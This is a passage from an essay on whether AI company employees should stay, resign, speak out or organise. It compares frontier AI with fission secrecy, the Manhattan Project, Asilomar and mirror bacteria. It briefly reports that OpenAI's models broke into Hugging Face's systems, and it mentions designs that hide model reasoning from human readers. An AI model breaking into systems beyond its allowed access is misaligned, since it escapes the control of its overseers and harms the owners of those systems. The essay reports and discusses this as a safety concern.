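Companies also argue that if they held back, someone worse would take their place. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that slowing down recursive self-improvement would be good, but that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". thezvi relays a shorter version from a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company: "you can't do safety from second place". Mint calls the reasoning circular and impossible to disprove.

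Parts of this argument can at least be made precise. Suppose a careful company would cause a catastrophe with probability 10% if it developed advanced AI first, and its rival with probability 20%. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 15%. But a closer race leaves less time for testing. If that raises each company's risk by a third, the average is back at 20%, the same as if the careful company had stayed out. The case for joining therefore depends on how much safer the company is than its rival and how much it speeds up the race, and its own staff are badly placed to judge either.

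A rival can reason the same way about its own competitors. Bengio notes that each American company claims to be the only one that will deploy the technology morally. He rejects the argument because he thinks none of them is prepared to build it safely. Joining the race can also make it look respectable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who says that if a company as worried as Anthropic builds AI, it seems acceptable for anybody to do so.

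*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how this belief works inside a company. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left about three months before he wrote the letter. He believes that the company recruits altruistic people and that Dario Amodei cares deeply about the world, and this is part of what worries him. Staff who believe that their company is more likely than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, so a compromise on safety that protects its lead can feel like a sacrifice for humanity.

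Zarkesh thinks this helps explain why the company's position changed. At first the company was unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it saw pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Commercial pressure could also explain much of this change, and the evidence in his letter isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

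Zarkesh's more original point is that Anthropic justifies pushing ahead partly by distrusting its rivals, so thinking better of them would weaken its case. He says this gives the company an incentive to stay pessimistic about Sam Altman and OpenAI. Its staff have a personal incentive too, since people who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work may be harmful. Zarkesh admits that he did not recognize the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, he says in the closing part of the letter that he had been too prejudiced against Altman.

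Leaving doesn't end motivated reasoning, though. Someone who has resigned wants to believe that resigning was right. Zarkesh also formed his current view during hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media, who have biases of their own. He calls OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, a "true olive branch". But Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist concedes the figures are hard to compare between companies, and it adds that outsiders can't verify them. Zarkesh acknowledges that OpenAI may favour this measure because it suits the company's competitive position.

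Recent events are some evidence against the assumption that rivals always carry on. In September OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, and Anthropic has since announced a six-week delay to the pretraining of new frontier models. Neither case shows a company slowing down because its rival did. OpenAI acted after a series of security failures, and Webtekno could not establish whether OpenAI's pause was still in effect.

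Amodei answers critics by describing a "race to the top", in which safety techniques from the leading developer spread to the others. If that happens, a careful company can do good without finishing first. Zarkesh thinks this approach has failed because Anthropic alienated the people it hoped to influence.

### People who are hard to replace

The argument for staying is stronger for some employees than for others. Bengio himself says there are real reasons to remain at a frontier company, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. A specialist who can find a dangerous flaw before release may be better than any other applicant for the job. This matters because, as Parfit's example of the miners shows, people do the most good where nobody else would step in.

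Resignations also change who remains. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers would speak up about a failed safety test, and 50 of those 100 resign. If the company hires 50 replacements and one in ten of them would speak up, the number falls from 100 to 55. The company still has 1,000 researchers and will probably build its models almost as fast, but it is more likely to ignore a warning, so the resignations may raise the risk.

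Whether such people can use their position is less certain. Bengio thinks safety efforts inside the companies are not slowing the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Safety researchers are replaceable too. If the runner-up for the post would have found the same flaw a week later, staying only gets the flaw found a week sooner.

Employees who work on making models more capable sometimes claim both that somebody else would do their dangerous work just as well and that nobody else would argue as strongly for caution. Both can be true of the same person, but the second claim needs its own evidence, such as a launch that the person delayed.

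## Scientists who stopped work because of a shared danger

Scientists have occasionally given up work they considered dangerous, even when others could have done it in their place. In 1939 a few physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission from Nazi Germany, and in 1944 one physicist left the Manhattan Project. Biologists paused some genetic experiments in 1974, and since 2024 another group of biologists has argued against creating a kind of bacterium that doesn't exist yet. The biologists have had more success than the physicists, partly because they had less to give up.

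### Keeping fission secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear bombs in 1933, five years before anyone discovered that uranium atoms can split. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, describes how Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists agree to share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Szilard predicted that many people would think action premature until it was too late. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the methods he was considering at the time.

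News of fission reached New York in January 1939. A uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it, and if each split releases enough new neutrons, they can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Only two groups were trying to find out how many neutrons each split released, one at Columbia University, where Szilard worked with Enrico Fermi, and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot.

When Szilard suggested secrecy, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be conservative. By his account, Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions. After German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia in March, Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, outvoted Fermi, and Fermi asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay the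 Columbia papers.

By early April a group in Washington had also agreed to withhold its results, and two leading British physicists had promised their support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that a fission bomb was feasible but agreed to take part. Under the plan, journals would record when each paper arrived, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, and cooperating laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. Laboratories that stayed out would not see the others' results. Access to those results was therefore what Mancur Olson called a selective incentive, a benefit that only contributors receive.

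Joliot refused on April 7. He believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. He also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, and if others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. As far as the French knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. Weart thinks that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made it more plausible. Fermi had written to Joliot in February, two days after Szilard's first letter, but didn't mention secrecy.

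Columbia then published too. On April 22 the French team reported that each fission releases three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The report led physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and official research began in both countries. But German chemists had discovered fission, and their colleagues could probably have measured the neutrons themselves, so secrecy might only have delayed them.

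A pact that needs everyone to join can easily fail even when most people are willing. If ten laboratories were each 90% likely to join, independently of one another, the chance of all ten joining would be only 35%.

Another attempt succeeded in 1940 because it relied on journal editors instead of laboratories. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded the editors to send papers on fission to his committee, which held back the sensitive ones and planned to publish them later with their original dates. Within a few weeks, the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, without government help. The war had changed physicists' minds about secrecy, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

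This secrecy may have hindered the German project. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, and a senior colleague asked him not to publish. German physicists later got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and never obtained enough of the rare alternative, deuterium. But Fermi and his colleagues continued the research they had stopped publishing, and several of them went on to build the bomb. They shared the goal of defeating Germany, so they had a reason to keep their results from German physicists but not to stop working.

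### One departure from Los Alamos

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the British team at Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project was designing the atomic bomb. In a 1985 essay that Miller (2005) quotes, he explains that he had convinced himself the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany from using one. He never expected them to drop it, even on the Germans.

In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. When it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project, Joseph Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once the German threat had gone.

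Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined mainly out of fear of a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the same essay, he considers why they stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the bomb would work as they had calculated. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought all of these people were a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. None of the people he describes argued that someone else would build the bomb anyway, although most of them could have said so truthfully.

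Rotblat pieced these reasons together from conversations before he announced his decision and others much later, because he wasn't allowed to discuss the decision at the time. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He refuted it easily, but they still insisted that he keep his reasons for leaving to himself. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

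Rotblat's silence about his reasons prevented most of the good his resignation might have done. Jonathan Glover describes spirals in which one refusal makes the next easier, but these depend on colleagues knowing why someone refused. The project tested its bomb less than seven months after Rotblat left. People who resign from AI companies today can at least explain their reasons in public.

Rotblat moved into medical research and spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons, but he wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose. People who join a dangerous project because a rival might get there first could write down beforehand what evidence would show that this reason no longer applies. His colleagues' behaviour suggests that it is easy to find a new reason once the work is under way.

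### The pause on recombinant DNA

According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, scientists did not try to police themselves like this again until 1974. They were concerned about recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working on ways to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned to warn him about what might happen if the combined DNA got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg recalls that several scientists feared such bacteria could escape and cause cancer, and that his team put off its experiments until it could be sure there was no risk.

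By 1973 other researchers had a simple method for joining DNA from almost any two sources. In April 1974 Berg met a small group of colleagues, one of whom said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. That July, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, for instance inside bacteria. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated". The letter's eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new method and stood to gain a great deal from using it.

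Nobody could punish a scientist who ignored the letter, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that compliance was universal. That is hard to confirm, because the Soviet Union was then secretly starting a biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, and outsiders had no way to check what its laboratories did.

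Universal compliance was more likely because these researchers knew one another, needed to publish their results, and in many cases depended on the same funder, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). If 150 researchers had decided independently, each with a 99% chance of complying, there would have been only a 22% chance that all of them complied. Private promises had worked less well. Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) describes how the NIH shared certain hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed an agreement on precautions, and how several of them broke it.

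In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end it without detailed restrictions. On the third evening, lawyers described how a court might hold scientists liable for injuries. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves. Berg's committee spent the night drafting a statement. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen.

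Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) said in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most experiments could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat in the laboratory. At the highest, they had to work behind air locks and shower before leaving. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, remained off limits.

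Rules replaced the voluntary pause after seven months. The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories that received federal money. Full guidelines followed in July 1976, and the NIH could withhold funding from anyone who broke them. It did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978.

Commercial interest was only beginning. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, notes that company representatives attended Asilomar. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method during the pause, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. If the alarm had come five years later, some of the scientists would have been accountable to investors.

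### Whether Asilomar was a false alarm

Evilutionary Biologist's *Asilomar '75* (2008) points out that many of the fears turned out to be unfounded. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, as many scientists had expected. An opponent of pausing AI could argue that the biologists delayed useful research for nothing.

Fredrickson replies that we should judge Asilomar only by what the participants could have known at the time, leaving out both the enormous benefits that followed and the absence of disasters. He was director of the NIH when it wrote the guidelines, so he is partly defending his own work, but his point is sound. A driver who slows down in fog hasn't made a mistake just because the road turns out to be empty. The participants also recognised that many hazards might prove smaller than they feared, and the guidelines included a way to relax the rules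 as evidence came in.

Berg has suggested that this early caution may have contributed much to the technology's later success. Common rules helped research proceed safely, but it is less clear that they reassured the public. Fredrickson describes about five years of angry hearings, town meetings and court cases after Asilomar, though the reaction might have been worse without the conference.

The objection is more serious when Asilomar is used as a precedent for AI. Researchers worked with weak bacteria in controlled laboratories, learned that the danger was small and relaxed the rules. If they had found a serious danger, they would have faced a much harder choice between public safety and a revolutionary technology, and nobody knows whether restraint would have lasted twenty years. Containment is also harder with AI, as OpenAI found in July when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

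### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it.

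*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., December 2024) warned that mirror bacteria might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread like an invasive species. The 38 scientists who wrote it recommended banning research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and said funders should refuse to pay for it. Most of them had doubted the danger at first, and some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

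Some scientists who warned against mirror cells had earlier supported making them. DeMarco reports in *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* that mirror cells came up at a 2018 workshop where the US National Science Foundation asked synthetic biologists for new projects. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute recalls that none of the 80 or 90 researchers in the room thought they were a bad idea. The following year the foundation awarded $3 million to design and build mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Recipients of that grant later joined the warning, as did Glass. Kate Adamala had been working on a mirror cell and changed course in 2023, according to Common Dreams.

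These scientists had a motive to find reasons for carrying on, so their reversal deserves some weight. But they didn't give up much. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and DeMarco cites an estimate that creating them would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. Mirror molecules could be useful in long-lasting drugs, but chemists can make them without mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues recommended no new restrictions on most mirror-molecule research and wanted much of the work on ordinary synthetic cells to continue. The signatories could therefore keep their careers and most of their research programmes. Companies don't seem to be racing to build a mirror bacterium either, so few people would gain by ignoring the warning.

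Since then, several organisations have looked for ways to develop rules in response to the warning. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict. This matters because work on ordinary synthetic cells could also make a mirror cell easier to build. In July 2026 RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned this year of potentially catastrophic consequences, and experts met in Singapore in September to discuss regulation.

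The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for global rules and for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. According to РБК-Україна's *Дзеркальне життя*, American government documents now mention mirror organisms, and the United States and China could still agree to limit work on mirror ribosomes, which would make mirror proteins. These efforts have not yet produced a binding international ban.

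The danger remains uncertain because nobody has ever observed a mirror bacterium. British scientific advisers cited by kz24.news say its reversed structure might help it evade the immune system but could also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells.

### How frontier AI compares

| | Fission, 1939 | Manhattan Project, 1944 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
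| Size of the community | Two groups with the key results | Thousands of scientists and engineers | About 150 people at Asilomar | 80 to 90 people at the 2018 workshop | Thousands of staff at a few leading companies |
| Money at stake | Hopes of nuclear power | About $2 billion of government spending | Little so far | A $3 million grant | Computing deals worth $500 billion at one company |
| Distance from the result | Six years | Less than seven months | Already possible | 10 to 30 years | A few years, according to some insiders |
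| Clarity of the danger | Most physicists doubted a bomb was near | Obvious | No evidence of harm, but a short list of experiments to stop | Untested, but one clear line | Experts disagree, and there is no agreed line |
| Control of funding | Spread across countries | A government that wanted the bomb | Mostly the NIH | Largely public funders | Investors and customers |
| Outcome | One refusal ended the pact | One scientist left | A seven-month pause, then rules | Signatories changed course, but no binding ban | Undecided |

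Four cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, especially since all four are famous and failed attempts at restraint may be poorly recorded. Restraint is probably easier when the result is far off, but neither distance nor proof of harm is essential. In 1974, biologists paused experiments they could already do, though they had no proof the experiments were dangerous. They could say exactly which experiments to stop. Both groups of biologists had little money at stake, and their main funders could turn restraint into a rule, whereas the Manhattan Project's funder wanted the work to continue.

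Frontier AI clearly meets at most one of the five conditions. Only a few companies train the leading models, so an agreement would need few signatures, although Joliot's refusal shows that a single holdout can undo even a small agreement. The other conditions are much less favourable. AI companies have enormous sums at stake and already sell the models they would have to stop improving. Researchers disagree widely about how large the danger is.

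AI development also has no obvious threshold like that of the mirror cell, which either reproduces or doesn't. Recursive self-improvement, Jacob Coxon's main fear, doesn't provide a clear line, because companies can approach it gradually. Claude already leads part of Anthropic's AI development, and nobody has agreed how large that share can grow before the company should stop.

No public body funds most frontier training, so none can attach conditions to that money as the NIH did. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to pause this year and can reverse those decisions. Governments could put pressure on the suppliers of advanced chips and large data centres. There are few of these suppliers, as there were few journal editors working with Breit in 1940, but unlike the editors, they earn more when the work goes ahead.

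## Employees who speak out, resign or organise

The biologists who paused their genetic experiments in 1974 mostly knew one another, and eleven signatures were enough to start the pause. Frontier AI companies employ thousands of people, and a worried researcher there usually can't tell how many colleagues would join a protest. Their average level of worry has less effect on whether they join than one might expect.

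### Why worried people stay quiet

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter assumed that each person joins a protest once a certain number of others have joined, and called that number the person's threshold. Suppose ten researchers are deciding whether to criticise their company in public, each with a different threshold from 0 to 9. The researcher with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which prompts the one with a threshold of 1, and so on until all ten have spoken.

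If the researcher who needed one companion instead needs two, the first researcher speaks and nobody follows. An outsider would think that the first team was in revolt and the second had one eccentric, although the teams differ in only one of their ten members and the average threshold has risen from 4.5 to just 4.6.

The economist Timur Kuran explained in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) where such thresholds come from. People often hide what they want because they would lose friends or promotion by being honest. That penalty shrinks as more people speak up, but the discomfort of pretending doesn't, so a person speaks once the discomfort exceeds the penalty. Suppose the penalty is $100,000 multiplied by the share of colleagues who are still silent, and a researcher would pay $30,000 to stop pretending. She speaks once 70% of her colleagues have, or once 40% have if a frightening incident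 doubles her discomfort.

Kuran used this account to explain why almost nobody foresaw the collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989. He also noticed that people afterwards exaggerated how long they had opposed those governments, because opposition had become popular. People may therefore worry a lot without saying so, and may exaggerate their worry once many others suddenly speak out.

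### A letter that was easy to sign

On July 28, 2026, staff of several AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which Samuel Marks signed. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that AI systems could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

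The staff asked for a way to slow AI development, without saying whether anyone should use it. Much of the press missed this distinction. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report, said that staff had urged the government to slow AI development.

The petition had about a thousand signatures on its first day, according to *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (Washenko, 2026). It had 1,171 by July 29, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives 1,224 soon afterwards. thezvi also reports a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures on the first evening by its number of employees on LinkedIn.

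| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Support among researchers was probably higher than these shares, because the headcounts include people in sales, law and administration. The signers were also unusually senior, and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

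John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A thousand people can each worry privately without knowing that the others do too, and a public list of names lets them find out. Releasing about a thousand names on the same day helped, because hardly anyone had to be conspicuously early. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing these mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

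thezvi credits the wording for much of the support. The organisers separated preparing to slow down from slowing down, and avoided words such as "pause" and "shutdown". They also didn't spell out how bad the danger might be. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, could sign while saying he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, signed because he thinks the world is in a deadly race and has to coordinate to survive.

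Mild wording makes people more willing to sign a letter, but it also makes each signature less informative. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter that accused the companies of having "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, according to The Spokesman-Review. Staff probably became more worried between 2024 and 2026. But the later letter criticised no employer, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, so signers risked almost nothing. A researcher could learn from the list that many colleagues wanted the option of slowing down, but not how many would give anything up for it.

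### What colleagues said after Coxon resigned

Resigning on September 8 was a much bigger sacrifice for Jacob Coxon than a signature would have been. His post had about 140 million views by the next day, according to Alberto's *The Singularity Paradox*. Nobody inside Anthropic seems to have been surprised. "Jacob took the group chat public," one employee wrote to colleagues, according to a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times. Another wrote that it was what they had all been saying.

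Several people then said similar things under their own names. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% on the same day. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down. On September 10 Mikita Balesni of OpenAI posted an estimate worded almost the same as Hubinger's, and on September 11 Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Connor Leahy, who lobbies for AI regulation at the non-profit ControlAI, called this "a bit of a dam break" and said people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist.

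In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi describes Coxon as the tipping point of a preference cascade of the kind Kuran analysed. The timing fits, and Balesni's wording suggests that he was following Hubinger. But Kuran's account needs adjusting, because these researchers hadn't been hiding their views from one another. They already had group chats, and some joked that they had lost count of them. They had kept their views from outsiders, and it became much easier to speak publicly once a colleague had done so and the public had taken him seriously.

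OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is a rival explanation. Nine people told the New York Times that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met after it to discuss what to do. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had resigned in February with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). His resignation had no comparable effect. By September the break-in may have made enough employees readier to act that a single resignation could set off a chain. But Sharma's letter was also cryptic about his reasons, while Coxon's accusation fitted in one sentence, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

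### Leaving and staying

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to an organisation that is getting worse. They can leave, which he called "exit", or try to change it from within, which he called "voice". Exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about the decline are often the first to leave, and fewer critics remain to push for change. But voice also depends on the possibility of exit, since managers pay more attention to a critic who might leave.

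Bengio argues for resigning in his open letter of October 2026. He doesn't expect governments to regulate AI in time, and he thinks the heads of AI companies have warned about the risk for years without doing enough about it. People who leave could work on safer designs elsewhere, so his argument doesn't depend on resignations slowing the companies down. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to his non-profit, LawZero, which he says now mainly lacks time and people.

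The blogger Scott Alexander makes the best-known case for staying. He supports a worldwide pause but expects that efforts to get one will fail, as thezvi explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. "SURA" is Alexander's term for stopping unilaterally and raising awareness. If there is no pause, he argues, humanity's chances depend on how many people inside the companies care about alignment, and those are the people who would answer a call to quit.

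Some invented numbers illustrate the disagreement. Suppose a worldwide pause has a 10% chance of happening, and humanity's chance of survival is 90% with a pause and 60% without one. Suppose also that a wave of resignations makes a pause five percentage points more likely but weakens safety work at the companies. The resignations then do more good than harm only if they lower the chance of survival without a pause by less than about 1.8 points. If that chance starts at 10% instead of 60%, the limit rises to about 4.7 points. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone unless there is a pause should therefore be much more willing to resign. Alexander puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 25%, which makes his preference for staying reasonable if he is right about the other effects.

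thezvi doubts that he is. A moderate number of public resignations might improve safety even without a pause, he argues, and he rejects outright the idea that dangerous work is acceptable because someone else would do it.

Hirschman warned that when an organisation's failures harm everyone, leaving doesn't protect the person who leaves, and the worse things get, the more convinced people become that they must stay to prevent something worse still. That reasoning could keep a researcher at a company however badly it behaved. Researchers who stayed at OpenAI to influence it may have become less able to do so. A former researcher there told Fortune (2024) that colleagues focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, were "being increasingly marginalized".

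Resigning and speaking out can also reinforce each other. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned this autumn and complained that he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He isn't mainly worried about extinction. Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, publicly called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct". Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wants more resignations and more speaking out. He argues that companies give way because they fear that staff will see them as villains, which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people.

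### What a staff organisation could do

Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help employees act together to hold a company to its safety commitments. She encouraged those who were staying to consider "how to use your leverage in staying".

Some AI staff had already begun to organise over other issues. In May 2026 employees of Google DeepMind in Britain voted to unionise, the first at a frontier AI company to do so, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. They were concerned about military uses of AI, not pay.

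In November 2026 Scott Alexander proposed on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that safety-minded staff at each company form an organisation, not necessarily an official union. It could press for outside evaluators or more safety staff, and make trouble if executives broke a promise. Alexander thinks executives might welcome this because it would give outsiders more reason to believe their promises.

Alexander's most ambitious idea is for employee organisations at different companies to coordinate. Suppose OpenAI's leaders want to build a looped transformer, a design in which more of the model's reasoning happens inside the network and less appears as text that people can read, and they say Anthropic will build one first if they don't. OpenAI's staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic tried. If so, both groups could refuse to build it. Alexander admits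 that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still do so.

Such a refusal would be a conditional commitment, a promise to act that binds only if a stated number of others, or specific named people, do the same. It addresses the reason Coxon heard from colleagues at Anthropic, that nobody else would act responsibly.

American law gives these groups some protection. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 covers "concerted activity", meaning two or more employees acting together over pay or working conditions, with or without a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union machinists fired for walking out of a freezing workshop. Companies may not dismiss people for belonging to such a group or planning demands with colleagues.

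But the danger has to concern the workplace. On Alexander's reading, human extinction wouldn't count, because it would harm employees no more than anyone else. Recursive self-improvement might count, because it threatens researchers' jobs. Staff who strike over a project could therefore lose their protection if they do it to save humanity rather than their jobs.

The Act also excludes supervisors and managers, which could rule out many senior researchers. A company can permanently replace people who strike over working conditions, although the strikers keep a claim to later vacancies. A Columbia law professor explains in Deccan Herald's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that employers can delay recognising a union for years and that the penalties for illegal dismissal are very weak. The usual remedy is back pay minus what the person has since earned elsewhere, so an AI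 researcher who quickly found another well-paid job would receive little. Employers only have to bargain with their own staff, so the law is poorly suited to a danger that several companies create together.

Competition law also complicates Alexander's plan. AI companies fear that an agreement to slow down would violate it, and he points out that workers' organisations get more leeway. They lose that leeway when they combine with employers to limit competition, so a strike that executives had quietly encouraged might be illegal. Alexander concedes that his example may be a borderline case. He would welcome the strike anyway, partly because he thinks AI could arrive before the courts ruled, but the employees would face the lawsuit.

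He relies more on the scarcity of top researchers than on the law. If a dozen of them threaten to leave, he argues, their company will negotiate regardless of what the law requires. This seems to conflict with the excuse that somebody else would do the work anyway, since anyone who is easy to replace has little bargaining power. But both can be true, because a company that could fill one post within a month might take years to fill fifty. Lovely and Alexander both warn that researchers will lose this bargaining power once AI systems can do the research.

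### Contracts that take effect only if enough people sign

Conditional commitments usually take the form of an assurance contract, in which people pledge to contribute to a shared goal but owe nothing unless enough others pledge too. Crowdfunding sites work this way. Suppose 100 researchers can each pledge to stop working on a dangerous design, and the pledges take effect only if at least 60 sign. Stopping costs each signer $50,000, and success is worth $80,000 to each of the 100, whether or not they signed.

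| How many others sign | Result of signing | Result of not signing |
|---|---|---|
| 58 or fewer | $0 | $0 |
| Exactly 59 | $30,000 gain | $0 |
| 60 or more | $30,000 gain | $80,000 gain |

Signing carries no risk if the protest fails, but someone who expects it to fail has no reason to sign. In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed that the organiser pay everyone who signed if the pledge falls short. A payment of $1,000 would make signing the better choice in the first row as well. The organiser would owe at most $59,000, and nothing if the pledge succeeded.

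In the last row, people are still tempted to let others stop. Requiring all 100 signatures would eliminate that row, and signing would then be the best choice whatever the others did, which is why Tabarrok calls the contract dominant. But a single refusal could defeat the plan, as Frédéric Joliot's did in 1939. A real campaign would probably have to require fewer signatures and accept some free riding.

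Conditional pledges can also restart a stalled protest. In the second team of ten researchers, only one person spoke, because nobody was willing to be second. If each privately told a trusted outsider how many companions they needed, the outsider would discover that all ten would speak if the other nine did. Nobody would have to reveal their views to anyone else until that was certain. The same method would work for a strike across two companies, but each group would need to know what the other company was building, and an employee could be fired for telling them.

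### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three outspoken safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Wang had written that it was hard to overstate the danger of speeding towards recursive self-improvement, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Korbak had posted on September 11 that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

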